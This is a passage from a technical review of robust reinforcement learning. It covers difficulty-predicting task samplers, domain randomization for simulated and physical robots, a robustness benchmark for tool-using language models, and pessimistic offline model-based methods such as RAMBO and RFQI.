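Searching a much larger pool for harder settings can make training worse, even though the predictions take little compute. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPTS's performance collapsed on a simulated walking task when the pool was eight times the size of the batch.

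Picking the hardest settings from a larger pool of candidates tends to make them more alike, because neighbouring settings tend to be about equally hard. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly, and the trainer varies the strength of its main engine from 4 to 20. If weaker engines are always harder, the ten hardest of 20 random candidates have strengths between 4 and about 12, while the ten hardest of 640 lie between 4 and about 4.25. Training on the ten from the larger pool gives the policy nearly the same practice in every episode and gives the predictor no new data on stronger engines.

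Qu and colleagues prove that, for any continuous measure of difficulty with a single peak, a batch of fixed size clusters near the maximum difficulty as the pool grows. The probability that every setting in the batch is within a given small distance of that maximum approaches 1. Wang and colleagues had reduced this clustering in their reinforcement learning experiments by filling part of each batch with random settings, but Qu and colleagues found that performance still deteriorated with larger pools.

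Their own method, Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS), scores the batch as a whole. It looks for the set $T$ of $B$ candidates that maximizes

$$\sum_{p\in T}\hat\ell(p)\;+\;w\sum_{\{p,p'\}\subseteq T}\|p-p'\|^2,$$

where $\hat\ell(p)$ is the predicted loss and $w$ sets the importance of diversity. For example, suppose three engines have strengths of 4, 4.1 and 8 and predicted losses of 100, 99 and 90. With $w=1$ and a batch of two, the two weakest engines score $199+0.01$, while the engines at 4 and 8 score $190+16$. PDTS selects the second pair, giving up a little predicted difficulty for a wider spread. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so PDTS uses an approximate algorithm.

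The diversity term depends on the units of the parameters. In one of the robot-arm tasks, joint torque varies over a range of 18 and joint damping over a range of 1.9. Without rescaling, a full-range difference in torque would count about 90 times as much as one in damping.

PDTS also replaces the score $m+5\sigma$ with posterior sampling. It draws $z$ once per round and scores each candidate by the resulting prediction. Where the predictor is uncertain, its predictions vary from round to round, so an uncertain setting sometimes ranks among the hardest without a weighted bonus for uncertainty. This method requires only one prediction per candidate. With both changes, PDTS can use a pool 64 times the size of the batch.

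### Results with domain randomization

Both groups tested their methods on LunarLander and ErgoReacher, and Qu and colleagues also used Pusher. Each update used ten settings, and the learning algorithm was TD3.

| Task | Varied parameters | MPTS pool | PDTS pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | Main engine strength 4–20 | 25 | 640 |
| ErgoReacher: touch a goal with a robot arm | Damping 0.1–2 and maximum torque 2–20 at each of four joints | 250 | 640 |
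| Pusher: push a puck to a target | Puck friction 0.004–0.01, puck damping 0.01–0.025 | 50 | 640 |

The baselines included plain domain randomization and a method that gives more weight to the worst of ten random settings. A third baseline, exact selection, simulates 20 settings and trains on the hardest ten. The CVaR figures below are average returns over the worst tenth of test settings.

Wang and colleagues found that MPTS and exact selection both improved CVaR and average returns on ErgoReacher. On LunarLander, MPTS had the highest CVaR, more than 20 per cent above plain randomization, and one of the best average returns, while exact selection did badly on both measures. The researchers also tested engine strengths outside the training range, from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Every method performed poorly on the hardest of these, but MPTS did best.

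Exact selection did worse than MPTS on LunarLander, even though it ranked settings by simulated returns and MPTS ranked them only by predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing the worst settings often means picking unsolvable ones, whereas MPTS also selects for uncertainty. If so, MPTS did better because it trained on a better mix of settings, and the comparison doesn't show that predictions identify hard settings better than simulation does. A fairer comparison would use an exact method that also reserved part of its batch for exploration.

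The experiments also don't measure the tenfold saving calculated for the worst tenth. Wang and colleagues had exact selection keep half of its settings to make training stable, so MPTS needed half as many simulated episodes per update. The saving in time was smaller on the walking task, where the policy adapts to each setting from a few episodes. Exact selection took 1.35 times as long as uniform sampling there, so avoiding the extra episodes saved about a quarter of exact selection's running time. On LunarLander, MPTS took about as long as plain randomization.

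PDTS had the highest CVaR on all three tasks, beating plain randomization by more than 8 per cent on each and by 73 per cent on LunarLander. LunarLander's return combines rewards and penalties, so that percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. PDTS also reached plain randomization's best average return with 2.4 times fewer training steps on Pusher and 1.3 times fewer on LunarLander. Its lead was larger on these two tasks than on ErgoReacher. Qu and colleagues think this is because a batch concentrates more easily when only one or two parameters vary.

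Two more tasks used camera images, with PPO as the learning algorithm. In one, a gripper had to stand a peg upright under varying light, and in the other, a four-legged robot had to reach varying goals. PDTS had the best success rate over the harder half of settings on both. Its running time and memory use were similar to those of the other methods except exact selection, which has to render images for twice as many settings.

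### When the predictor is wrong

The predictions are rough. On ErgoReacher, the correlation between predicted and actual losses stayed near 0.4. On LunarLander, it rose above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. Wang and colleagues calculated these correlations within the selected batches, whose settings are similar to one another, so the correlation over the whole range of settings may be higher.

Even rough predictions can be useful. If predicted and actual losses follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.4, the tenth of settings with the highest predicted losses is on average 0.7 standard deviations harder than a random setting. The tenth that is actually hardest averages 1.75 standard deviations harder, so choosing by prediction misses much of the difficulty. But simulating 20 random settings and keeping the hardest ten yields settings that average only about 0.8 standard deviations harder,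 and it takes twice as many episodes as simulating ten settings chosen by prediction.

If the predictor rates an easy setting as hard, the trainer simulates it, and the return corrects the mistake. But if it rates a hard setting as easy, the trainer may never simulate it and so never correct the mistake. EPOpt would find such a setting whenever it drew it, whereas MPTS and PDTS depend on uncertainty, random settings or diversity to find it.

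Predictions also become outdated, because each one relies on the returns of an earlier policy. Wang and colleagues bound the error by the sum of the predictor's error for the current policy and the change in loss caused by the next update. They prove that a small enough update preserves the ranking of the candidates, but the permitted size depends on the smallest gap between any two candidates' losses. If 250 losses are scattered uniformly over a range of 300, the closest two differ by only about 0.005 on average. Preserving every rank would require extremely small updates, though selecting a useful batch doesn't require a perfect ranking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MPTS has weaker guarantees than exact CVaR training.

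Qu and colleagues tested how much the predictor's design matters on the walking task. They tried a deeper predictor, a shallower one and a simple feed-forward network without the encoder.

| Method | CVaR, worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | −69.8 | 38.9 |
| PDTS | −22.4 | 40.4 |
| PDTS, deeper predictor | −30.5 | 44.4 |
| PDTS, shallower predictor | −41.2 | 33.6 |
| PDTS, feed-forward predictor | −41.1 | 33.0 |

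The weaker predictors still improved the worst tenth considerably, but their average returns fell below those of uniform sampling because the policy lost more in easier settings than it gained in the hardest ones. A predictor that assumes difficulty changes smoothly could also miss a setting that is much harder than its neighbours, such as a joint stiffness at which an arm starts to vibrate. This test did not include such a setting. Qu and colleagues list the smoothness assumption, and the need for parameters that carry information about difficulty, as limitations.

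### Fewer runs in the same simulator

The predictor cannot replace the simulator, because it outputs only one number for a whole episode. Training a policy requires the states and rewards that follow each action, so the trainer still has to simulate every selected setting. The predictor's training data come from the same runs. A follow-up, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), keeps this loop, in which the trainer repeatedly selects settings, runs the current policy in them and adds the results to the record.

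The trainer must still choose the parameter ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and recommends first measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical. The warning applies particularly to methods that search for hard combinations. ErgoReacher's eight parameters vary independently, so a large pool may contain arms with one very weak joint and three very strong ones. If such an arm is hard to control, the predictor will tend to select it, even if no one would build an arm that way.

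MPTS and PDTS, like EPOpt, need access to the simulator only at the start of an episode, when the trainer sets the parameters. The trainer must also know each parameter's value and be able to set it on request, which plain randomization doesn't strictly require. For example, a workshop with ten robot arms of slightly different, unmeasured masses could train a policy on all ten and average the results. But it couldn't use a predictor based on mass to choose the next arm, because it wouldn't know the masses, and it couldn't produce a heavier arm if the method selected one.

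## Modifiable simulators in practice: robots and software agents

Robotics researchers who vary a simulator's parameters mostly draw them at random (domain randomization) rather than search for the worst setting. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026), a survey of ways to move policies from simulators to real robots, lists domain randomization among the most popular methods. It gives adversarial training two sentences, which cite only RARL. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) discusses 232 works and gives worst-case training one paragraph, on EPOpt and RARL. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, calls domain randomization the "dominant mitigation" for the mismatch between simulation and reality.

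These descriptions reflect how much researchers write about each method. Nobody seems to have counted how many robots run policies of each kind, and He and Xu warn that the proportions in their hand-picked collection don't estimate frequencies in the field.

In He and Xu's view, worst-case training helps when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but needlessly lowers performance otherwise. Convenience probably matters too, because plain randomization can work with very little access to the simulator. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), each parallel copy of the simulator starts with random joint stiffness and damping, between 0.3 and 3 times the default, and keeps those values until training ends. EPOpt's rule could still select the worst episodes from these copies, but a search like M2TD3's wouldn't work because it has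 to try new values as the policy changes.

The ranges used in real projects can also be much narrower than those in the benchmarks. *ASAP* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot, varies one of the motor controllers' gains between 92.5 and 105 per cent of its default and the control delay between 20 and 40 milliseconds. Only friction varies widely, from 0.2 to 1.1. In the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, by contrast, one of the ant's legs can have 75 times its reference mass. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend making the simulator as accurate as possible before training a policy to cope with the remaining differences from reality. The worst setting in the range may then not be much harder than the average one, in which case worst-case training helps less.

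### Tests on physical robots

Domain randomization has long been used on hardware. He and Xu recount that in 2017 an object detector trained only on randomized synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018 a robot pushed objects using a policy trained entirely in simulation with random mass, friction, damping and delay.

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies only on simulated data and tested them in more than 10,000 trials on real two-armed robots. The policies were vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. In the simulator, Jin and colleagues separately varied the background, the lighting, irrelevant objects on the table, the camera position and the table height. Varying table height and camera position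 improved performance on the real robots more than varying backgrounds or lighting.

They also found that redrawing the random features at every frame worked better than drawing them once per episode. They think this directs the model's attention to the objects that matter for the task. The finding concerns a scene's appearance and layout, and it may not extend to mass or friction, because changing those at every step produces motion that no real object shows. More realistic rendering and physics also helped, with diminishing returns. None of the training methods they compared selected the worst setting.

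No published study seems to have used a physical robot to test a policy trained by strict worst-case selection of simulator parameters. The two surveys mention no hardware results in their passages on worst-case training. The closest test is in *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), which trains a group of searchers to propose the simulator settings that currently give the agent the most difficulty. Both in simulation and on real robots, its policies generalized better and gave less variable results than policies trained with uniform randomization. But the method deliberately keeps the proposed settings diverse and doesn't maximize the lowest return. Its results are therefore evidence that concentrating on difficult settings can help a real robot, but not that max-min training can.

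A strict test would be laborious. Testing ten payloads on ten floor surfaces, with 30 episodes per combination as in the M2TD3 experiments, would take 3,000 trials per policy. A programme as large as that of Jin and colleagues could therefore compare only three policies.

Even the evidence for randomization comes mostly from single laboratories. He and Xu graded the main claim of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer between robots, tasks and simulators. In 145, the experiment isolated the claimed cause of the improvement. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

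### What Isaac Lab lets a trainer change

NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) is a modifiable simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). Trainers can change almost everything that the methods in the earlier sections vary, although when and how they can change it may depend on the setting.

| What the trainer changes | When | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, velocities and motor commands | During a run | Directly on the GPU |
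| Mass, friction, contact offsets, joint armature | During a run | Through the ordinary processor (CPU) |
| Textures, materials and lighting | During a run | Through the CPU |
| Size of a shape, type of collision model | Only before the run starts | In the scene description |

The CPU route matters because Isaac Lab gets its speed largely by keeping simulation and learning on the GPU. If 16,384 copies run 1,000-step episodes, a method that sets parameters once per episode changes about 16 copies per step on average, whereas an adversary that acts at every step changes all 16,384. The CPU already limits some tasks. On one, a workstation with a single GPU and a fast CPU nearly matched a server with two GPUs and slower CPU cores.

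Episodes now take very little time to simulate. A task in which an arm opens a cabinet drawer ran at over 1.6 million steps per second on eight GPUs with 16,384 copies, including the time for learning. At that rate, the 48,000 episodes of EPOpt's hopper experiment would take about 30 seconds, so discarding nine tenths of the later ones would waste little time. Tasks with cameras run much more slowly because rendering takes most of the computation, so predicting which settings are hard saves more time there.

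This design suits branching from a state fairly well, even though branching is in principle the most demanding kind of access. A trainer could give three groups of copies different masses before the run, then write the same positions and velocities into all three. The masses would never change, and the states would go directly to the GPU. Robust MPO's cubes could work the same way, with one size per group. Searching continuously over cube sizes would be awkward because every new size would require a restart.

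### Automatic domain randomization

Isaac Lab also includes automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a physical robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training starts with narrow parameter ranges. He and Xu write that the method widens these ranges as the policy improves, creating a curriculum from easy settings to hard ones.

The five floors from the discussion of feasibility show how this differs from choosing the worst setting. Suppose training starts on the high- and medium-friction floors, and the range widens whenever the policy earns at least 50 on the most slippery floor included so far. Policy A earns 90 on the medium-friction floor, so the low-friction floor is added. A earns only 20 there, so the range stops growing. Training continues to favour A because it still has the best average over the three floors, 70 against B's 65. A worst-case method given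 the same three floors would select B.

Automatic randomization does better instead if both methods may use all five floors. The frictionless floor leaves the worst-case objective unable to distinguish between the policies, but automatic randomization never expands its range to include that floor. It avoids hopeless settings without FARR's separate evaluators, but it does not protect the lowest return within the range it reaches.

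Widening each parameter's range separately can also miss dangerous combinations. A policy may cope with a heavy torso on an ordinary floor and a light torso on a slippery floor, but still fall when the torso is heavy and the floor is slippery. Searching over all the parameters together is more likely to find that case.

### Wrong ranges, missing parameters and unusable simulators

All of these methods rely on some simulator setting resembling the real task. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) argues that general physics engines cannot cover the variety of real robots and their surroundings. Even for a single robot, the simulator may have no such setting.

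The simplest failure is a parameter with the wrong range. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) first tested this in simulation, on tasks such as opening a cabinet drawer, with the cabinet in different positions in training and test. Training on the initial distribution was not enough, but transfer succeeded after the method updated the distribution. The same approach then worked on two physical robots with a small number of real trials. One of the tasks was to put a peg swinging from a soft rope into a hole. Choosing the worst cabinet position from the initial range would not have helped, because the right position was poorly represented there.

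A wider range is the obvious remedy, though a range can also be too wide. *PIN-WM* (2025), which deals with moving objects without gripping them, argues that uniform ranges often cover far more variation than the real world contains and produce cautious policies that perform worse. Its method measures the physical parameters and varies them around the measured values.

Some real effects have no parameter in the simulator. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which, in 2018, randomizing the dynamics was not enough, and the motors had to be modeled better before transfer worked. Simulators also commonly omit batteries. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and changes with temperature and age. A robot that accelerates hard may therefore get less torque than any simulated robot did, whatever mass and friction the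 trainer chose.

Engineers can often add the missing effect. Isaac Lab has motor models with an adjustable delay, and others in which a neural network trained on hardware data predicts the motor's response. Researchers used custom models of delays and torque limits to train Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to run at up to 5.2 metres per second, nearly three times its default limit. The trainer can vary a delay within sensible bounds. A neural network may be more accurate, but its weights have no such bounds, and WR2L's early experiments showed how an adversary can exploit the lack of bounds.

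Cloth is harder because its material properties can't be seen and are hard to measure. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu report, a policy trained with randomized images and dynamics succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on the easiest real cloth task, but only about 40 per cent on diagonal folding and 47 per cent on hanging. They conclude that more aggressive randomization has narrowed this gap less than any other approach.

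A simulator may also exist but be unusable for the task. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), one method was to mirror a wheeled robot in a physics simulator as it drove. This failed mainly because noisy sensor readings put the simulated robot in the wrong state and because resetting the simulator took too long. The method amounts to branching from a real state, which is much harder than branching from a simulated one.

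Human behavior is especially hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators usually give humans predefined movements and simple reactions, which a policy may learn to exploit. A trainer can vary a simulated pedestrian's walking speed, but that doesn't capture how a surprised person will react to a robot.

### Software agents: AgentRobustBench

Language models that use software tools are often trained and tested under unrealistically clean conditions. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the model calls by writing its name and arguments. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between clean tests and messy deployment as a sim-to-real gap. They took 199 tasks, each with a known correct tool call, and altered them in 22 ways. Each alteration is based on a bug report from a software project or on a published study.

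| What changes | Number of types | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 4 | A typing error in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Tools on offer | 6 | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Names and descriptions that guide the choice | 6 | A costlier tool with "Fast" in its name | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | 6 | A time-out or a rate-limit error | About 30 points |

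The 21 tested models handled noisy text well but handled misleading descriptions and tool errors badly. Larger models were not reliably more robust. One family lost 30 points to tool errors at 8 billion parameters and 40 at 32 billion. However, the tested models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and the only closed one is OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025.

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization to a model with 3 billion parameters. They kept an existing reinforcement learning recipe, called ToolRL, but replaced its clean training tasks with altered ones, drawn uniformly from the first 16 types in the table. They left out tool errors, which appear only after the model makes a call and so can't be included in a fixed set of training examples. A second version kept about half of the tasks clean. The accuracies below, in per cent, are calculated from the published losses.

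| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Clean | Noisy text | Extra tools | Misleading descriptions | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL, clean tasks | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL, altered tasks | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| ToolRL, half clean and half altered | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

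Training on altered tasks did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean ones. Across all the altered tests, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent, close to that of a 14-billion-parameter model trained for tool use. Accuracy rose most on misleading descriptions, by about 12 points. Accuracy with extra tools didn't change, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity.

The improvement on tool errors is more surprising because training included none. Failures after an error fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. Cases in which the model gave up without a second call fell by about 140, while wrong second calls rose by about 34. Zhou and colleagues infer that training on difficult inputs makes the model more persistent. The table also shows that clean training had lowered the starting model's accuracy after errors from 37.1 to 32.3 per cent, so about half of the later gain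 only reverses that drop. The rest is uncertain because the margin of error on each loss is around seven points.

Another experiment is relevant to Pinto and colleagues' objection that nobody can list every parameter that matters. Training on only noisy text and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. Training on a set that was no larger but also included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3 per cent. Robustness therefore extended to an alteration missing from training, but the gain was only a little over a third of that achieved by including the alteration.

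ToolRL with altered tasks is domain randomization and does not try to select the worst case. A version that did would give more weight to tasks with misleading descriptions, where accuracy is lowest. Training also helped most on those tasks, so selecting the worst case might work well, but the experiments don't test this.

### Which parts of a software task can be copied

A trainer can copy some parts of a software task exactly. A tool description in training can be the same text that the deployed agent will read, whereas a robot's simulated mass only approximates the real one. A conversation is also easy to branch. The trainer can save everything up to the first tool call, then continue from there with a time-out, a rate-limit error or a malformed reply. Comparing the outcomes would give the minimum over next states that Robust MPO calculates. This requires a program that answers the model's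 calls during training, which a fixed set of examples does not provide.

The systems behind the tools are harder to copy. AgentRobustBench replaces the first result with an error message and gives full credit if the model then makes the correct call. In a real payment system, a request that times out may already have gone through, and a second call could pay the bill twice. Repeating a call after an authorization error is usually pointless until someone supplies valid credentials. A model could learn these differences only from a simulator that tracks payments and permissions, and an outside company that runs the service may not provide a copy to train on.

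Users are even harder to simulate. Zhou and colleagues had language models rewrite requests and insert typing errors. They had to use an older model, GPT-4o-mini, for the typing errors because stronger models tended to correct the mistakes silently or refuse to make them. The tasks also end after a single request, so the user never answers a question, misunderstands a reply or changes their mind. One of the tested model families was trained on longer conversations, but with simulated users, and a model trained this way can adapt to the quirks of the simulation, just as a robot can.

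All the tests use constructed alterations, not traffic from deployed agents. The bug reports show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how often, so weighting all 16 training types equally is a choice of convenience. A worst-case objective would need only the list of reported failures, not their frequencies.

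## Replacing the simulator with models learned from data

A trainer who has no simulator with adjustable parameters may still have recordings of the real system. A neural network can learn a transition model from these recordings by predicting each next state from the previous state and action. The agent then trains inside this network, which researchers often call a world model.

However, recordings have gaps, and a worst-case search tends to exploit the network's errors, as happened when WR2L produced a physically impossible pole. How well a learned model can replace the simulator therefore depends on what the recordings cover and how the search is kept to realistic cases.

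### One model for each machine

In their 2020 paper, Mankowitz and colleagues tried the most direct replacement, using transition models learned from data instead of perturbed simulators to generate the alternative next states in Robust MPO. They had in mind a factory where several robots do the same job, or a plant with several cooling units. Wear, calibration errors and small manufacturing differences give each machine slightly different dynamics, so a trainer could fit one model to each machine's records.

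To imitate this situation, the researchers generated separate datasets for several pole lengths in cart-pole swing-up and several masses in pendulum swing-up. They fitted the models to between 100 and 1,000,000 data points for each length or mass. With little data, the models were inaccurate and the policies performed poorly. With more data, the learned models gave better results than the simulators, especially under large perturbations, and as the data increased further, the results converged to those of the simulator-based version.

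Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that an accurate but imperfect model produces adversarial examples in a small region around the correct next state, which makes the agent more robust. Some arithmetic supports this idea. Random errors lower the minimum across the settings, just as randomly sampled actions did in Robust MPO's target. If the next state is worth 70 under all three settings, model errors with a standard deviation of 4 lower the minimum to about 66.6 on average. Errors of 1 lower it only to 69.2, and errors of 40 lower it to 36, which mostly reflects noise. Prediction error thus acts like an extra uncertainty set, but its size depends on the amount of data rather than on the trainer's choice. Adding errors of a known size to the simulators' next states would test the hypothesis directly.

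The experiment still relied on simulators. All the data came from simulators in which the researchers had changed the pole length or mass, and the agent trained in a nominal simulator. Each model imitates an existing machine, so if no robot in a real factory has a worn gearbox, no model will represent one. The worst case stays fairly realistic for the same reason, and because Robust MPO only chooses among the models and never adjusts one to make its predictions more harmful.

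### RAMBO: a pessimistic model from one dataset

Many trainers have recordings from only one system. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything in the environment. An agent that trains in a learned model may then discover actions that nobody recorded and for which the model wrongly predicts a high return. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), address this problem by making the model pessimistic. Their objective is

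$$\max_\pi\;\min_{T\in\mathcal M_D} V^\pi_T,\qquad \mathcal M_D=\{\,T:\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[\,\mathrm{TV}(T_{\mathrm{fit}},T)^2\,]\le\xi\,\}.$$

Here $V^\pi_T$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $T$, and $T_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the model that best fits the dataset $D$. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. The average covers only the states and actions in $D$, so the constraint does not restrict the model elsewhere. The adversary can choose a model that predicts disastrous outcomes for any action not in the data, so the policy learns to avoid such actions.

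RAMBO solves this problem approximately in four steps.

1. Fit several neural networks to the dataset. Each predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward.
2. Starting from recorded states, let the current policy act in the model for two or five steps.
3. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, using both recorded and simulated transitions.
4. Update the model to lower the policy's return, then go back to step 2.

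The fourth step minimizes

$$\lambda V^\pi_T-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\,\log T(s',r\mid s,a)\,].$$

The first term makes outcomes that are better than expected less probable. If an action has an expected return of 50 and the model can produce outcomes worth 60 or 40, the update shifts probability from the outcome worth 60 to the one worth 40. The second term rewards accurate predictions of the recorded transitions. With a small $\lambda$, the second term outweighs the first wherever data exist.

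The guarantee has two parts, which Uehara and Sun had proved in 2021. First, with high probability, a policy's return in the worst permitted model is a lower bound on its true return. Second, the policy that solves the max-min problem does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the dataset covers, so the data only have to cover one good policy. Coverage depends on how often that policy visits each state and action, relative to how often they occur in the data. If a good policy spends 10 per cent of its time in situations that make up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 100, and the bound can be ten times as loose as with a ratio of 1. RAMBO uses a fixed $\lambda$ and alternating updates instead of solving the problem exactly, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its results.

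Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Over 12 datasets from the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, RAMBO scored 826 in total, against 773 for the best earlier method and 694 for RAMBO without the adversarial updates. For the 826 total, the researchers used the best of three hyperparameter settings on each dataset. When they chose the settings without looking at test returns, the total was 786, which is the fairer figure to compare with 694. RAMBO did worse than most competitors on datasets that contained expert behaviour. On six maze tasks it scored 67 in total, against 378 for the best method without a model, possibly because model-based agents move too aggressively and hit walls.

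An impossible prediction does less harm in RAMBO than in WR2L. If the model wrongly predicts that an untested torque will throw the robot on its back, the policy avoids that torque, as intended. This protects against gaps in the data but not against changes in the robot. The D4RL tests ran the policies in the same simulated environments that had produced the recordings, so they don't show how the policies would perform on a robot with a heavier torso.

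### Making the pessimism controllable

RAMBO's adversary is hard to control because the range of $\lambda$ between no effect and failure is narrow. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, point out that Rigter and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.0003 or zero. On one half-cheetah dataset, raising it to 0.005 made no clear difference to the critic's estimates. At 0.05 the estimates diverged to extremely low values, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

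Their alternative, ROMI, sets the degree of pessimism as a distance $\xi$. For each recorded transition, it samples states within $\xi$ of the recorded next state and finds the lowest value that the critic gives to any of them. ROMI trains the model only to predict recorded transitions, but a second network chooses how much each transition counts, to bring the values of the model's predictions close to these lowest values. Training the model only to match the values would not be enough, because a robot that has slowed down and one that is about to fall could have the same value, although the following steps would be very different.

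This should help keep the worst case realistic. If the angle and angular velocity of a pole agree in every recording, no set of weights would train the model to separate them. Qiao and colleagues varied $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 without a collapse, and larger values consistently lowered the critic's estimates. ROMI scored a total of 954 on D4RL, while RAMBO scored 804 in the same comparison. ROMI also beat RAMBO on all nine datasets of a second benchmark, NeoRL. The trainer still has to choose $\xi$ before training, and these tests too used the environment that produced the data.

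In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the test environment by adding random noise to every state change, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of that change. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets. ROMBRL is their method, MOBILE is a model-based method that penalizes uncertain predictions, and CQL uses no model and lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions.

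| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

RAMBO lost a fifth of its score with noise despite its worst-case objective, and most of the loss seems to come from the walker. After training on one walker dataset, RAMBO scored 14 with noise, compared with the 87 that Rigter and colleagues reported without it. Chen and colleagues took noise-free scores for the competing methods from a public code repository, so differences between training runs may explain part of the drop.

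RAMBO updates the policy and the model each as if the other were fixed. ROMBRL instead treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so its policy update also accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response and how the limit on the model's distance from the data would take effect. In a test on the walker, anticipating the model's response alone improved returns only slightly, and most of the gain came from including the limit. ROMBRL's guarantee again requires data that cover a good policy, and assumes that the true system lies within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of the fitted model. Chen and colleagues found that the best $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the disturbance, so the trainer still needs some idea of how different the real system will be.

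They also applied ROMBRL to a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The agent learned from 111,305 transitions to make the plasma follow a target, and its average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for the next best method. The simulator was an ensemble of neural networks trained on records from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, and the researchers used it both to generate the data and to test the policies. The result shows that ROMBRL can handle a very noisy system, but not whether it could control the real device.

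### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

A trainer can also calculate a worst case from recorded data without learning a transition model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) does this with Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI). Ordinary fitted Q-iteration repeatedly trains a critic on targets $r+\gamma V(s')$ computed from a fixed dataset, where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state. RFQI instead uses targets based on the worst transition model within total variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one, with the worst case taken separately for each state and action.

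The calculation assumes a fail state, such as a collapsed robot that can't get up, where every future reward is zero. The worst model then moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the best next states to the fail state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 or a state worth 60, with equal probability, and $\rho=0.2$. The nominal average is 80. The adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the state worth 100 to failure, which leaves $0.3\times100+0.5\times60=60$. Panaganti and colleagues showed that the same number follows from the nominal data alone:

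$$\max_\eta\;\Big[(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max(\eta-V(s'),0)\big]\Big].$$

In the example, the expression reaches its maximum of $80-20=60$ at $\eta=100$. A neural network learns a suitable $\eta$ for every state and action, so nobody has to record data from a perturbed system.

RFQI's coverage requirement is stricter than RAMBO's. The recordings must cover the states and actions that any policy, even a bad one, could reach in the nominal environment. Panaganti and colleagues made their data more varied by having the recording policy take random actions 30 per cent of the time. RFQI itself never alters a simulator, but for one hopper dataset they first trained the recording policy in a simulator altered to restrict motor commands to 85 per cent of the normal range.

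Even with good coverage, the error bound is very loose. It contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$. Under generous assumptions about the other terms, limiting the sampling error to 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 would take about $2\times10^{15}$ transitions, while the experiments used between 100,000 and a million.

In those experiments, RFQI usually kept its return better than the ordinary version as the environment changed.

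| Robot and change | Ordinary return | RFQI return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30 per cent | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-cheetah, front-joint stiffness changed by more than 50 per cent | 4,300 | 5,500 |

After training on D4RL data, RFQI gave no advantage when the researchers changed the hopper's thigh stiffness or motor range, or the half-cheetah's joint damping or friction. They suspect the data were not representative with respect to those parameters. They also chose $\rho$ by trying several values. If they based that choice on returns in the altered environments, tuning required a modifiable simulator even though training did not. In later noise tests by Chen and colleagues, RFQI had the lowest average score of nine methods.

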